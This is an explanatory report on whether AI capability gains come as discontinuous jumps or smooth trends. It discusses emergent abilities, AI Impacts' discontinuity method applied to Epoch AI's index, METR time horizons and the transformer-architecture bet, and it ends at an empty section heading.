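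The threshold also depends on how easily someone can check the result. If software can recognise a correct solution and failed attempts do no harm, five independent attempts with a 37% chance of success each give about a 90% chance of at least one success, as good as a single attempt by the more reliable model. The tenfold reduction in errors matters much more for a task that nobody can check or safely repeat, such as moving money between accounts.

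### Jumps on smoother measures

Some jumps remain when researchers stop using all-or-nothing scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese test. Accuracy began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The same was true of two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability the model gave to the correct option. The change was more a bend in the curve than a leap.

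Luck in training can produce another kind of jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models to do addition, using many random seeds. The results fell into two groups, one good and one bad, with few in between. To rule out an effect of scoring, they replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any one token of the answer, averaged over the problems, and still found two groups.

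In studies where models trained from different random seeds either succeed or fail, larger models succeed more often. Suppose 20% of small models succeed and 80% of larger ones do. The average score then rises gradually with size, even though hardly any individual model scores near the average. A chart with one model at each size might show a sharp jump, but with another set of seeds the jump would appear at a different size. Developers can rarely afford to repeat their largest training runs, so they may not be able to tell whether a jump reflects a threshold of scale or a lucky run.

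*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracks several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, while a small transformer trains. These measures departed from their earlier trends at the same point in training. The paper argues that a simultaneous change is hard to attribute to the choice of any one measure. That is reasonable if the measures are independent, but word length and vocabulary could easily move together because both depend on which words the model produces.

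### New mechanisms inside the network

The case for a change in kind is stronger if the network has started to work differently inside. The classic example is *grokking*, which Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI found in small networks learning artificial mathematical tasks. The networks first memorised the answers, getting every training example right after about 1,000 steps but failing almost completely on new examples. Around 100,000 steps later, with no change to the training, they learned the rule and their accuracy on new examples suddenly rose towards 100%.

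Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer that had grokked modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, computed its answers, and tracked that mechanism through training. It had developed gradually long before the test score improved, and the sudden improvement came as the network discarded what it had memorised. So even when a new mechanism is real, a sudden jump in performance may not show when it formed.

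*Induction heads* in language models are a similar case. An attention head is a part of a layer that determines which earlier tokens to draw on. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Professor Lindqvist", the head makes "Lindqvist" more probable after the next "Professor", even if the name never appeared in training. It usually depends on another head, which passes each token information about the one before it.

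In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that induction heads form within a short window of training, when models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Changing the architecture to make these heads easier to form also changed when the improvement happened, which suggests that the heads caused the improvement. This causal evidence came from small models. For larger ones, the team mainly showed that the two changes happen together.

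Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent test in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used five sizes of Pythia, a set of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training, mostly every 1,000 steps. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. One task was to continue a repeated string. For each run that succeeded, the team compared the first saved copy that gave the right token with the copy just before it. The probability of the right token had stayed very small, then rose abruptly between the two copies.

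To find the cause, they took the attention patterns from the later copy, which could do the task, and inserted them into the earlier one, which couldn't. Replacing the patterns in 16 heads closed most of the gap between the two, although the rest of the earlier network was unchanged. In the repetition task, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that copied. Similar results on three more tasks suggest that the models had lacked the ability to attend to the right positions.

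An experiment on an artificial task supports this explanation. A small transformer had to predict a row of 16 binary digits, each of which depended on three digits in the row before. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply, and each drop came when the network learned which inputs mattered for one of the outputs. When Baherwani and colleagues biased its attention towards the right inputs, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

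The abrupt rise in probability would be weaker evidence without the experiment on attention. Probability is continuous, but it doesn't rise in a straight line with the network's internal scores. If the right token competes with one rival, its probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m)), where m is its lead in those scores. As m rises evenly from −4 to 4, the probability goes from 2% to 98%, with most of the rise in the middle. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection can therefore apply to some continuous measures too. Transplanting the attention patterns avoids this problem because it changes the mechanism directly and tests the effect.

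All these models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks are simple. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether harder abilities in larger models develop the same way. There is a little evidence that post-training can also build new mechanisms, such as the shortcuts in the invented-language experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues. However, the team identified those shortcuts from the model's written steps, not from its internal activity.

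### Can anyone see a jump coming?

If a jump comes from how answers are scored, developers can often predict it. When the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly, they can extend that trend and use the formula for exact answers to forecast when fully correct answers will become common. A threshold in pretraining loss would also help, because developers can forecast loss fairly well from smaller runs. But they would first have to know where the threshold lies, and they can't tell that for a task no model has yet solved.

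Abilities are harder to predict when they emerge at random times. In the Pythia experiments, all the models with 160 or 410 million parameters eventually learned the repetition task, but at different points in training. Some smaller models never learned it. For abilities like this, a developer might be able to estimate the chance that a model of a given size will succeed, but not the training step at which it will do so.

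The smooth overall loss can also hide these events. A model learns many small skills at different times, so the sudden changes can average out to a steady curve. Kangaslahti and colleagues, whose work Baherwani and colleagues cite, have developed a method for finding breakthroughs hidden in smooth loss curves that doesn't require researchers to specify in advance what to look for.

Acting on such a signal during a training run is further off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step process in which the developer would track an ability or an internal signal at regular points, set an acceptable range in advance, intervene if the measurement left that range, and then test whether the intervention had worked. No published system does all four steps at scale.

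Researchers have made more progress in predicting the effects of fine-tuning. They can find a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as flattering the user. Shifts along that direction during fine-tuning correlate with changes in the model's behaviour, and the same method can flag training data likely to cause such changes before anyone uses it. This work concerns a model's character more than its abilities, but it is some evidence that the effects of tuning can be predicted.

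### Three criteria compared

These studies contain three possible criteria for a change in kind: a jump on a continuous measure, the crossing of a practical threshold, and a new internal mechanism. An improvement often meets some of these criteria but not others.

| Case | Jump on a continuous measure | Practical threshold | New internal mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 models adding four-digit numbers | No | Only once exact answers are dependable | Not tested |
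| An agent going from 99% to 99.9% per step | No | Yes, for tasks of about 100 steps | Not required |
| Pythia models learning to copy | Yes, during training | No, the task is trivial | Yes |
| Grokking in small networks | Depends on the measure | No | Yes, but it grows gradually |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, makes a related distinction between jumps caused by the metric, transitions in systems of finite size, and the formation of a genuine mechanism. The second category comes from physics, where a change such as freezing is perfectly sharp only in an idealised, infinitely large system, and is steep but smooth in a finite one. The three categories are explanations for a jump, so they don't cover practical thresholds, which depend on what people need as well as on the model.

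When performance jumps on a continuous measure, that is evidence that the jump isn't an artefact of scoring, and a reason to distrust forecasts that assume a smooth trend. But it doesn't show that anything important has changed. For example, the Pythia models' performance jumped when they learned to copy a string, which ordinary software has always been able to do.

A new mechanism is the best evidence that an ability is new in kind. But this criterion alone is too easy to meet, because if models acquire many of their small skills through sudden internal changes, one training run could produce thousands of new mechanisms. The mechanism must also support a broad ability, as induction heads seem to do for learning from context. A new mechanism doesn't require a new training method, since both grokking and induction heads appeared while researchers continued the training they had started.

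For someone deciding whether an updated model matters, the practical threshold is usually the most relevant, and steady tuning can cross it without a jump or a new mechanism. The threshold has to be defined for a particular task and an acceptable failure rate, or almost any gain could qualify. For example, an accountant might need an error rate low enough to stop checking every entry. If a new version halves the errors but the accountant still has to check every entry, the model has improved without crossing that threshold.

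## How large must a jump be to count as a break from the trend?

A practical threshold depends on the task, so it can't show whether the field as a whole has sped up. That requires checking whether a model arrived much earlier than expected from past progress. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has a method for checking this for any technology, which measures the size of a jump in years.

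### Converting a jump into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the steps. A researcher chooses a metric, collects the record value at each date and works out how fast the record had been rising. The size of a jump, or discontinuity, is then

discontinuity = (new record − last record) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last record

In AI Impacts' example, the last record was 600 units, five years ago, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new invention reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the formula subtracts the time that passed, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth of expected progress at once has a discontinuity of zero.

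Estimating the earlier rate of progress requires most of the judgement. AI Impacts treats a trend as either linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. It uses the average rate between the first and last points of the stretch the researcher considers relevant. Two big steps in a row are enough for the researchers to adopt a faster rate for the future, but one is not.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least 100. It calls a discontinuity *robust* if a researcher judged the new point to be a clear departure from a well-established trend. If the older data are sparse or jagged, a new point can lie far from the best-guess line without being much of a surprise.

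### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty had at least one substantial discontinuity, but most of the jumps weren't robust. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a short message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of its trend. The invention of nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend.

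These results don't show how common such jumps are, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have made one. It suggests treating its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend. So even in this sample, most progress came from smaller steps or from jumps that weren't clear breaks.

A new method can transform a field without causing a ten-year jump in the trend of its results. Penicillin didn't cause one in American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image-recognition errors, though this comparison is weak because it uses only two years of earlier competition results. The rating of the best chess program had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018.

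The assumed shape of the trend can matter as much as the data. The *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially. But the sizes of Royal Navy ships also fit a hyperbola, a curve that keeps getting steeper as it approaches a fixed date. On that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

### Is AI likely to jump?

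The point of this history was to judge whether AI will improve abruptly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the arguments for expecting a jump and finds none convincing, but leaves the question open.

One of these arguments is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, so discovering it would bring a leap. A variant is that deep learning is already that algorithm and needs only more hardware and adjustment. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet discontinuities are rare. It adds that if the algorithm already exists, we would normally expect continuous progress as hardware improves. On this view, tuning could take AI to AGI without a visible break.

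Another argument is that AI systems will help to improve AI, so each advance will speed up the next. AI Impacts points out that this wouldn't strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before, though it could look like one if the growth rate rose fast enough. But AI Impacts says that feedback loops are common, and very few of them run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world.

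AI Impacts wrote this assessment before finishing the historical study. It described the base rate of large discontinuities as "extremely low" and mentioned about five verified cases of more than ten years, while the finished study has 20 robust ones. The base rate may therefore be higher than the assessment suggests, although the selection of cases makes it hard to say by how much.

AI Impacts also says it would expect more jumps near AGI if recent AI progress included at least one substantial discontinuity on a metric that people had already been trying to improve. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is an obvious candidate.

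### One scale for many benchmarks

Testing this candidate requires a metric that covers several years of models. Single benchmarks rarely last that long, because models soon score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It grew out of work by Ho and colleagues, who put 38 benchmarks on one scale. The scores of models tested on both an older benchmark and a newer one show how much harder the newer one is.

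Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from the statistics of school exams:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Capability is the model's ECI. Each benchmark has its own difficulty, and a slope that determines how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score

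1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) ≈ 72%

A model at 140 should score about 25%. On WeirdML, a machine-learning test with the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, the same two models should get 59% and 39%.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without using models' release dates or how much compute their developers used. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and those two values fix the rest of the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test, since both aim to capture a broad underlying ability.

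### How far ahead of the trend was o1?

OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It has an ECI of 135.77 in Epoch AI's scores, based on data from September 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the previous record of 130.00 on 20 June. The calculations below apply AI Impacts' method to Epoch AI's scores and are not findings of either organisation.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, has an ECI of 126.19. Over the 1.27 years from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by 3.81 points, or 3.0 a year. At that rate, the 5.77-point rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview would have taken 1.92 years. It took 0.23 years, so o1-preview was about 1.7 years ahead of the trend.

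That rate includes a slow period of roughly a year when GPT-4 led the index. The baseline could reasonably start in April 2024 instead, when GPT-4 Turbo began a series of faster gains. The same step looks much smaller against that faster rate.

| Baseline, ending with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Earlier rate | o1-preview's lead |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.0 points a year | 1.7 years |
| From GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 12.1 points a year | 3 months |

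The answer depends on the baseline because the calculation divides the gain by the earlier rate. A gain of almost six points equals nearly two years of progress at the slower rate and about six months at the faster one. Neither baseline is clearly right, since the longer one includes a lull and the shorter one depends on two models released ten weeks apart. Given Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between those two models could be anywhere from about one point to seven.

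The scores also change as Epoch AI adds data. In an older edition of the index, o1-preview has 135.24 points and its lead on the longer baseline is 1.4 years. In the newer edition, o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day, scores slightly higher than o1-preview. With o1-mini as the new record, the lead is 2.0 years.

We can avoid choosing a baseline by measuring how long models of the older kind took to catch up. The first model without o1-style reasoning to match o1-preview was a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, in February 2025, so o1-preview's lead lasted about five months. This figure needs no extrapolation, but it is only as precise as the scores, and nobody could have calculated it when o1-preview came out in September 2024.

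### Small releases hide large jumps

In Epoch AI's series of record scores, which runs from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the two largest steps came in 2024. The September release of o1-preview and o1-mini and the December release of the full version of o1, which scored 142.67, each raised the record by about six points. No other step was larger than 3.2 points.

Yet by AI Impacts' method, measured from GPT-4, the December model was only about seven months ahead of the trend, because the September release had already raised both the record and the earlier rate of progress. If OpenAI had held back its reasoning models until December, the previous record would have been Gemini 2.0 Flash at 135.16, and o1 would have been 1.4 years ahead. A company that releases its progress in frequent small updates will therefore produce smaller discontinuities than one that releases it all at once,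 even if both end the year with the same model.

Epoch AI provides a partial check on whether these jumps were robust. It calculated a range that should, nine times out of ten, contain the next record set by a model without o1-style reasoning. In mid-September 2024 the range ran from about 127 to 138, so o1-preview's score was high but unremarkable. In mid-December the top of the range was about 139, and o1 scored more than three points above it, which made the break from the old trend clear.

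None of this comes near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. At the recent rate of about 15 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 150 points, roughly four times the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. The threshold makes sense for ship sizes or building heights, where records go back centuries and ten years is a short time. AI moves so fast that even a two-year jump would be extraordinary. Anyone applying the method to AI needs a lower threshold, but there is no obvious level to choose.

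### A change of slope instead of a jump

A trend can also break without a jump if progress continues at a new rate, as in some of AI Impacts' historical cases. After the first jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year to rising by 164, but no single step in the record's history was more than ten years ahead of a straight-line trend.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a search for such a change in the ECI. It took 17 record scores up to December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that had to meet at some date. After trying 5,000 possible dates, it found the best fit with a bend on 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards, which is about 1.85 times as fast. (Epoch AI rounds this to a 90% acceleration.)

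When Epoch AI repeated the fit on resampled data, the speed-up was usually between 1.3 and 3.1 times, and the date it began was usually between March 2023 and August 2024. The bent line beat a single straight line in 80 to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the test penalised extra complexity. This is good evidence that there was some acceleration, but only weak evidence of how large it was. Epoch AI didn't compare the bent line with a smooth curve that steepens gradually.

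The bend comes five months before o1-preview, possibly because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet. The fit therefore couldn't include a sudden jump, so a steep line had to start earlier to pass through o1's scores.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) drops this restriction. It fits eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on four metrics and checks how well each predicts the later data. On three metrics, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had both a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI can't say exactly how fast progress is now. The main conclusions held when it filled in daily values between one record and the next to test whether more frequent releases could create a false acceleration.

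In the September 2026 data, the reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the older line by 6. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher, equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. By June 2026 it was about 18 points above the older line extended to that date. Roughly three quarters of that gap came from the steeper slope and the rest from the initial jump, so someone who looked only for a large jump in 2024 would have missed most of the change.

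### Time horizons

The other main measure of pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes half the time. Because horizons grow exponentially, the natural measure of speed is how long they take to double:

doubling time = time elapsed ÷ log₂(new horizon ÷ old horizon)

Epoch AI reproduces the horizons from METR's original set of tasks, and simple arithmetic on them gives the doubling times below.

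| Period | Change in horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.15 to 5.4 minutes | 6.5 months |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 5.4 to 18.7 minutes | 8.5 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18.7 to 289 minutes | 4.3 months |

The size of a jump also depends on the baseline. Progress in the last period was twice as fast as in the period before, but only 1.5 times as fast as in the first. Epoch AI's fit to METR's data shows a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

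The measurements are also imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes. If we use those limits instead of the central figure, the latest doubling time could be anywhere from about three months to nearly seven. A doubling time of seven months would hardly be an acceleration compared with the early 2020s.

On this measure, o1-preview wasn't a jump. Its horizon was 22.2 minutes, only slightly longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and it arrived about three weeks later than a trend doubling every 8.5 months would predict. A large jump in general benchmark scores can therefore coincide with ordinary progress on long tasks. Horizons grew faster over the following year, as developers released stronger reasoning models.

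The two measures show a fairly similar overall pace. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The conversion comes from comparing the same two sets of results, so this isn't independent confirmation.

The longest horizons are now near the limit of what METR can measure reliably. Measuring a long horizon requires many tasks of about that length, and testers must time people doing them. METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable, and the longest horizon was already about 17 hours in April 2026, according to the website Globaia. Until METR has longer tasks, its horizons can't show clearly whether progress has sped up or slowed since then.

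### How general and lasting is the acceleration?

Epoch AI found an acceleration on three metrics, which are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and developers have worked hard to improve their models. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

WeirdML, the fourth metric, shows no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions that recent training has focused on. The result supports the view that progress sped up only on the kinds of work developers trained their models to do. But Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

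An essay called *General capability* argues that the spacing of ECI scores depends on modelling assumptions, as with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same gain as going from 115 to 130. Epoch AI says a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. If that's wrong, and points are easier to gain higher up, steady progress would look like acceleration.

This objection is hard to dismiss, because the two trends cover mostly different parts of the scale. Record scores run from 126 to 138 for models without o1-style reasoning and from 137 to 162 for reasoning models. A stretched scale could therefore explain some of the difference between 6 and 14 points a year. It couldn't explain o1-preview's five-month lead over the older kind of model, which depends only on when each reached a given score. METR's horizons are also measured in ordinary units of time,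 though each doubling may not be an equal step.

Even a real acceleration might not last. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst argues that developers may be scaling up new methods that started from very low spending and are much more expensive to scale. Reinforcement learning fits this description, since spending on it was still small at the start of 2025. A company can multiply a small budget by ten far more easily than a large one, so growth should slow once the new method uses a large share of all compute. Popst adds that the acceleration began at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help, which is evidence against AI speeding up its own development as the cause.

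That explanation may be more plausible for recent progress. On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, it estimates that the pace of progress there has about doubled. The benchmark evidence uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's published figure, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders can't check those models' scores, and METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

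## How have forecasters and researchers judged which advances were fundamental?

Epoch AI could identify the 2024 acceleration only after more than a year of further results. Researchers and forecasters usually have to judge an advance much sooner. Some have made bets or given probabilities, so others can check how well they did.

### A bet on the transformer

Around March 2022, the AI researcher Jonathan Frankle of Harvard bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that a "Transformer-like model" would still have the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027. *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market that follows the bet, gives these terms. The code for the bet's website, *transformers-bet* (srush, 2022), dates from 2 March 2022.

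Rush gave his reasons that October on the CS224U podcast (*Podcast episode*, 2022). He found that nothing important in the core transformer design had changed in five years. The advances had come from datasets, pretraining and various extensions. He hoped the next five years would be different, partly because S4, a different design, was doing well on some tasks. He also doubted that transformers were special. They run faster than the alternatives on today's processors, and he thought it would be a real coincidence if the fastest design were also the smartest.

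Even so, Rush already expected to lose the bet. A very large training run takes years of planning, so developers avoid major changes. Chip makers then build hardware to suit transformers, which makes the alternatives even less attractive. Rush said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing. If he loses, that won't prove the transformer is the best possible design, because developers may have found it too expensive to switch.

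The bet is still open. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has had a nearly identical question since 2024, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art*, which is due to resolve on 2 January 2027. The two sites have given very different odds that transformers will still lead.

| Date | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 72% | |
| February 2025 | 90% | |
| August 2025 | | 56% |
| October 2025 | 98% | |
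| April 2026 | | 64% |

The wording doesn't explain the gap, because will_aldred and elifland wrote the Metaculus question about "transformer models", a narrower term than "Transformer-like" that should make a yes less likely. Manifold uses play money, and traders who are sure of the answer may not want to tie it up until 2027. The 98% on Metaculus came from only 19 forecasters.

Once the question resolves, a standard way to compare the forecasts is the squared error:

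score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a lower score is better. If the outcome is yes, the 98% forecast scores 0.0004 and the 64% forecast scores 0.13. If it is no, they score 0.96 and 0.41. The 98% forecast therefore has the better expected score only if the true chance of a yes is above 81%.

### What counts as a transformer?

Hybrid models, which combine attention with another way of carrying information forward, are the main threat to a clear result. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons and one of 100,000 needs about 5 billion. The model also has to store something for every token it has read.

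Linear attention avoids this growth by leaving out a step called softmax, which turns the comparisons into percentages. For each token, the network calculates a query q, a key k and a value v. The output at the current token t is then

Σ (q_t · k_i) v_i

where the sum runs over the tokens read so far. Each v_i counts in proportion to how well its key matches the current query, so this is a kind of attention. But one can rearrange the same sum as

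(Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q_t

The part in brackets is a matrix of fixed size. The model can add to it as each token arrives without revisiting earlier tokens, as a recurrent network such as the LSTM does. However, the model can no longer look up an individual earlier token.

Researchers can reasonably call the same type of layer attention or recurrence, and both names are in use. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of full attention. The paper's title classes such models under linear attention. Nathan Lambert's Interconnects newsletter article *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* calls the same type of layer a recurrent neural network.

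Under the wager's wording, who wins could depend on whether a hybrid model is labelled a transformer. The table shows how two hybrids would be classified under three possible definitions of a transformer. One of them, Nvidia's Nemotron-H, mostly uses Mamba-2 layers, which belong to the same broad family of designs as S4.

| Definition | Qwen3.5, largest version (15 of 60 layers use full attention) | Nemotron-H 8B (4 of 28) |
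|---|---|---|
| Has some full attention | Transformer | Transformer |
| Uses mostly full attention | Not a transformer | Not a transformer |
| Uses mostly attention, including linear attention | Transformer | Not a transformer, unless Mamba-2 counts as linear attention |

The counts leave out layers that don't pass information between tokens. The last definition comes from Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, which includes a rule to address the problem. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* lists the parts a model must have, including self-attention with several heads. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* instead counted any result too close to call as a yes, because nothing would have clearly surpassed transformers.

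Rush and Frankle seem to have left more to later discussion. On the CS224U podcast, Rush was asked whether a diffusion model (one that refines a whole output in steps) built from transformer blocks would count, and he said he would have to talk to Frankle. A trader on Manifold later asked him about mixture of experts and reported that it counts as long as the experts are transformers. Nobody in that discussion reported a ruling from Rush on hybrids.

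### How good are the hybrids?

The definition matters because hybrids have come into wider use. Early ones faded after a burst of interest in December 2023. Interconnects attributes the decline to awkward software, harder training and disappointing results at larger scale. By 2026, however, Alibaba, Nvidia, IBM and Moonshot had all released hybrids. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that Moonshot's recent Kimi K3 keeps full attention in only a minority of its layers.

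The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Ai2, a non-profit research institute, which announced a 7-billion-parameter model in Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026). According to Lambert, who took part in the release, it is almost identical to Ai2's earlier Olmo 3 except for the architecture, and pretraining was about twice as efficient. In the team's scaling experiments, the designs ranked as follows, from best to worst:

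1. Three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer
2. Gated DeltaNet only
3. Attention only, the standard transformer
4. Mamba-2 mixed with attention
5. Mamba-2 only

The second-place result counts most against Frankle's side because that design has no ordinary attention. If it led at full commercial scale, Rush would have a good claim to victory, although someone could still call the design linear attention. Mixing in recurrent layers doesn't always help, since both Mamba-2 designs did worse than the plain transformer.

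The advantage shrank after pretraining. When the team applied the post-training recipe from Olmo 3, the hybrid did better than the ordinary model on knowledge but worse on long reasoning. Lambert's best guess is that the recipe's examples, which mostly come from stronger models, suit the old architecture better. Software for running hybrids was also so immature that reinforcement learning took more compute than it did for the ordinary model. This is the pressure Rush described in 2022, in which years of work on transformers make a promising alternative look worse than it might be.

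Nobody outside the companies that make the best-known models can check their architecture. Lambert put the chance that at least one of the three leading closed models uses recurrent layers at about 50%, and called this a total guess. The wager's deadline could therefore arrive without either man knowing what kind of network has the top scores.

The open models are better documented. Tan, Shen and colleagues recorded the designs of 59 releases from 14 model families in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), and looked more closely at 11 strong open models. They found that designs had become more varied and that more of them combined different kinds of layer. But the ability to look up individual earlier tokens, which full attention provides, still had a role in the strongest models.

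The bet had no category for models that combine transformer layers with other kinds, but Frankle will probably win, since most people would call a model with some full attention "transformer-like". Rush was still close to right about the research. Albert Gu, whose work on S4 inspired the bet, went on to co-develop Mamba, and layers descended from that work now do much of the processing in some large models, alongside transformer layers.

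### When the design changes but the scores don't

People discussing AI progress on forums sometimes argue that a new kind of model can replace the old one without a jump in performance. Suppose a wholly recurrent model slowly catches up with transformers. Developers would have little reason to switch until it was at least as good, and at that point it might be only 1% better. The chart of record scores would show an ordinary small step, even though the field had just abandoned its main architecture.

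This is plausible, and it fits AI Impacts' finding that even transformative inventions often cause no large jump in the trend. It also means that a smooth trend in benchmark scores is no evidence that the present approach will last. Conversely, OpenAI's o1-preview was a large jump on Epoch AI's index, apparently without any new architecture.

Even within one model, new design and tuning can be hard to separate. Tan and colleagues describe several methods for turning a finished transformer into a hybrid. In one, the developer first trains a version with linear attention to imitate the original. The developer then restores full attention one layer at a time, measures how much closer each restored layer brings the copy to the original, and keeps full attention where it helps most. The resulting hybrid has a different architecture from the original but gets much of its ability from the original's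 training.

The wager also covers only architecture. One Manifold trader stopped betting against transformers after concluding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on RL instead, using methods like the one behind DeepSeek's R1. If that trader is right, the largest change in method since 2022 does not affect the bet.

### What 76% of AI researchers doubted

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). The panel also surveyed the wider field and received 475 responses. Of the respondents, 67% were mainly in academia and 19% were in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling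 up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents answered questions only on the topics they chose. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other embodied systems. The panel warns of this self-selection in its chapter on embodied AI, and the same caution applies to the answers about AGI.

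A bigger problem is that the phrase "current approaches" is ambiguous. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, during which OpenAI released o1 and DeepSeek released R1. A respondent might have counted o1 as a current approach or as the start of a new one. The report doesn't settle this. Its chapter on reasoning describes "large reasoning models" as research addressing the weaknesses of LLMs, alongside attempts to combine neural networks with formal logic.

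If "current approaches" meant pretraining ever larger models on ever more text, the majority may already have been right. Developers moved much of their effort to RL, and an AGI built with RL wouldn't contradict the majority's view. If the phrase included RL and everything else that companies were doing in early 2025, the majority made a much bolder claim, and the models of 2026 are evidence against it to the extent that they are approaching AGI. The survey can't show how many respondents understood the phrase each way.

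Fortune (2025) cited the result as support for Yann LeCun, who had said that "just scaling up LLMs" wouldn't produce human-level AI. But the survey asked about all current approaches, not only LLMs. LeCun's claim was only about scaling, so someone could agree with it and still expect an LLM with RL, tools and a good harness to reach human-level AI.

In the reasoning section, 61.8% (roughly 160 people) said that human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic of the kind AI researchers used before neural networks dominated. This suggests that many respondents thought symbolic techniques were missing. It is unclear how to measure that share, however. For example, when an LLM writes a program, runs it and reads the result, a symbolic system does the calculation, but the network determines what to calculate.

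### o3, a breakthrough on one test

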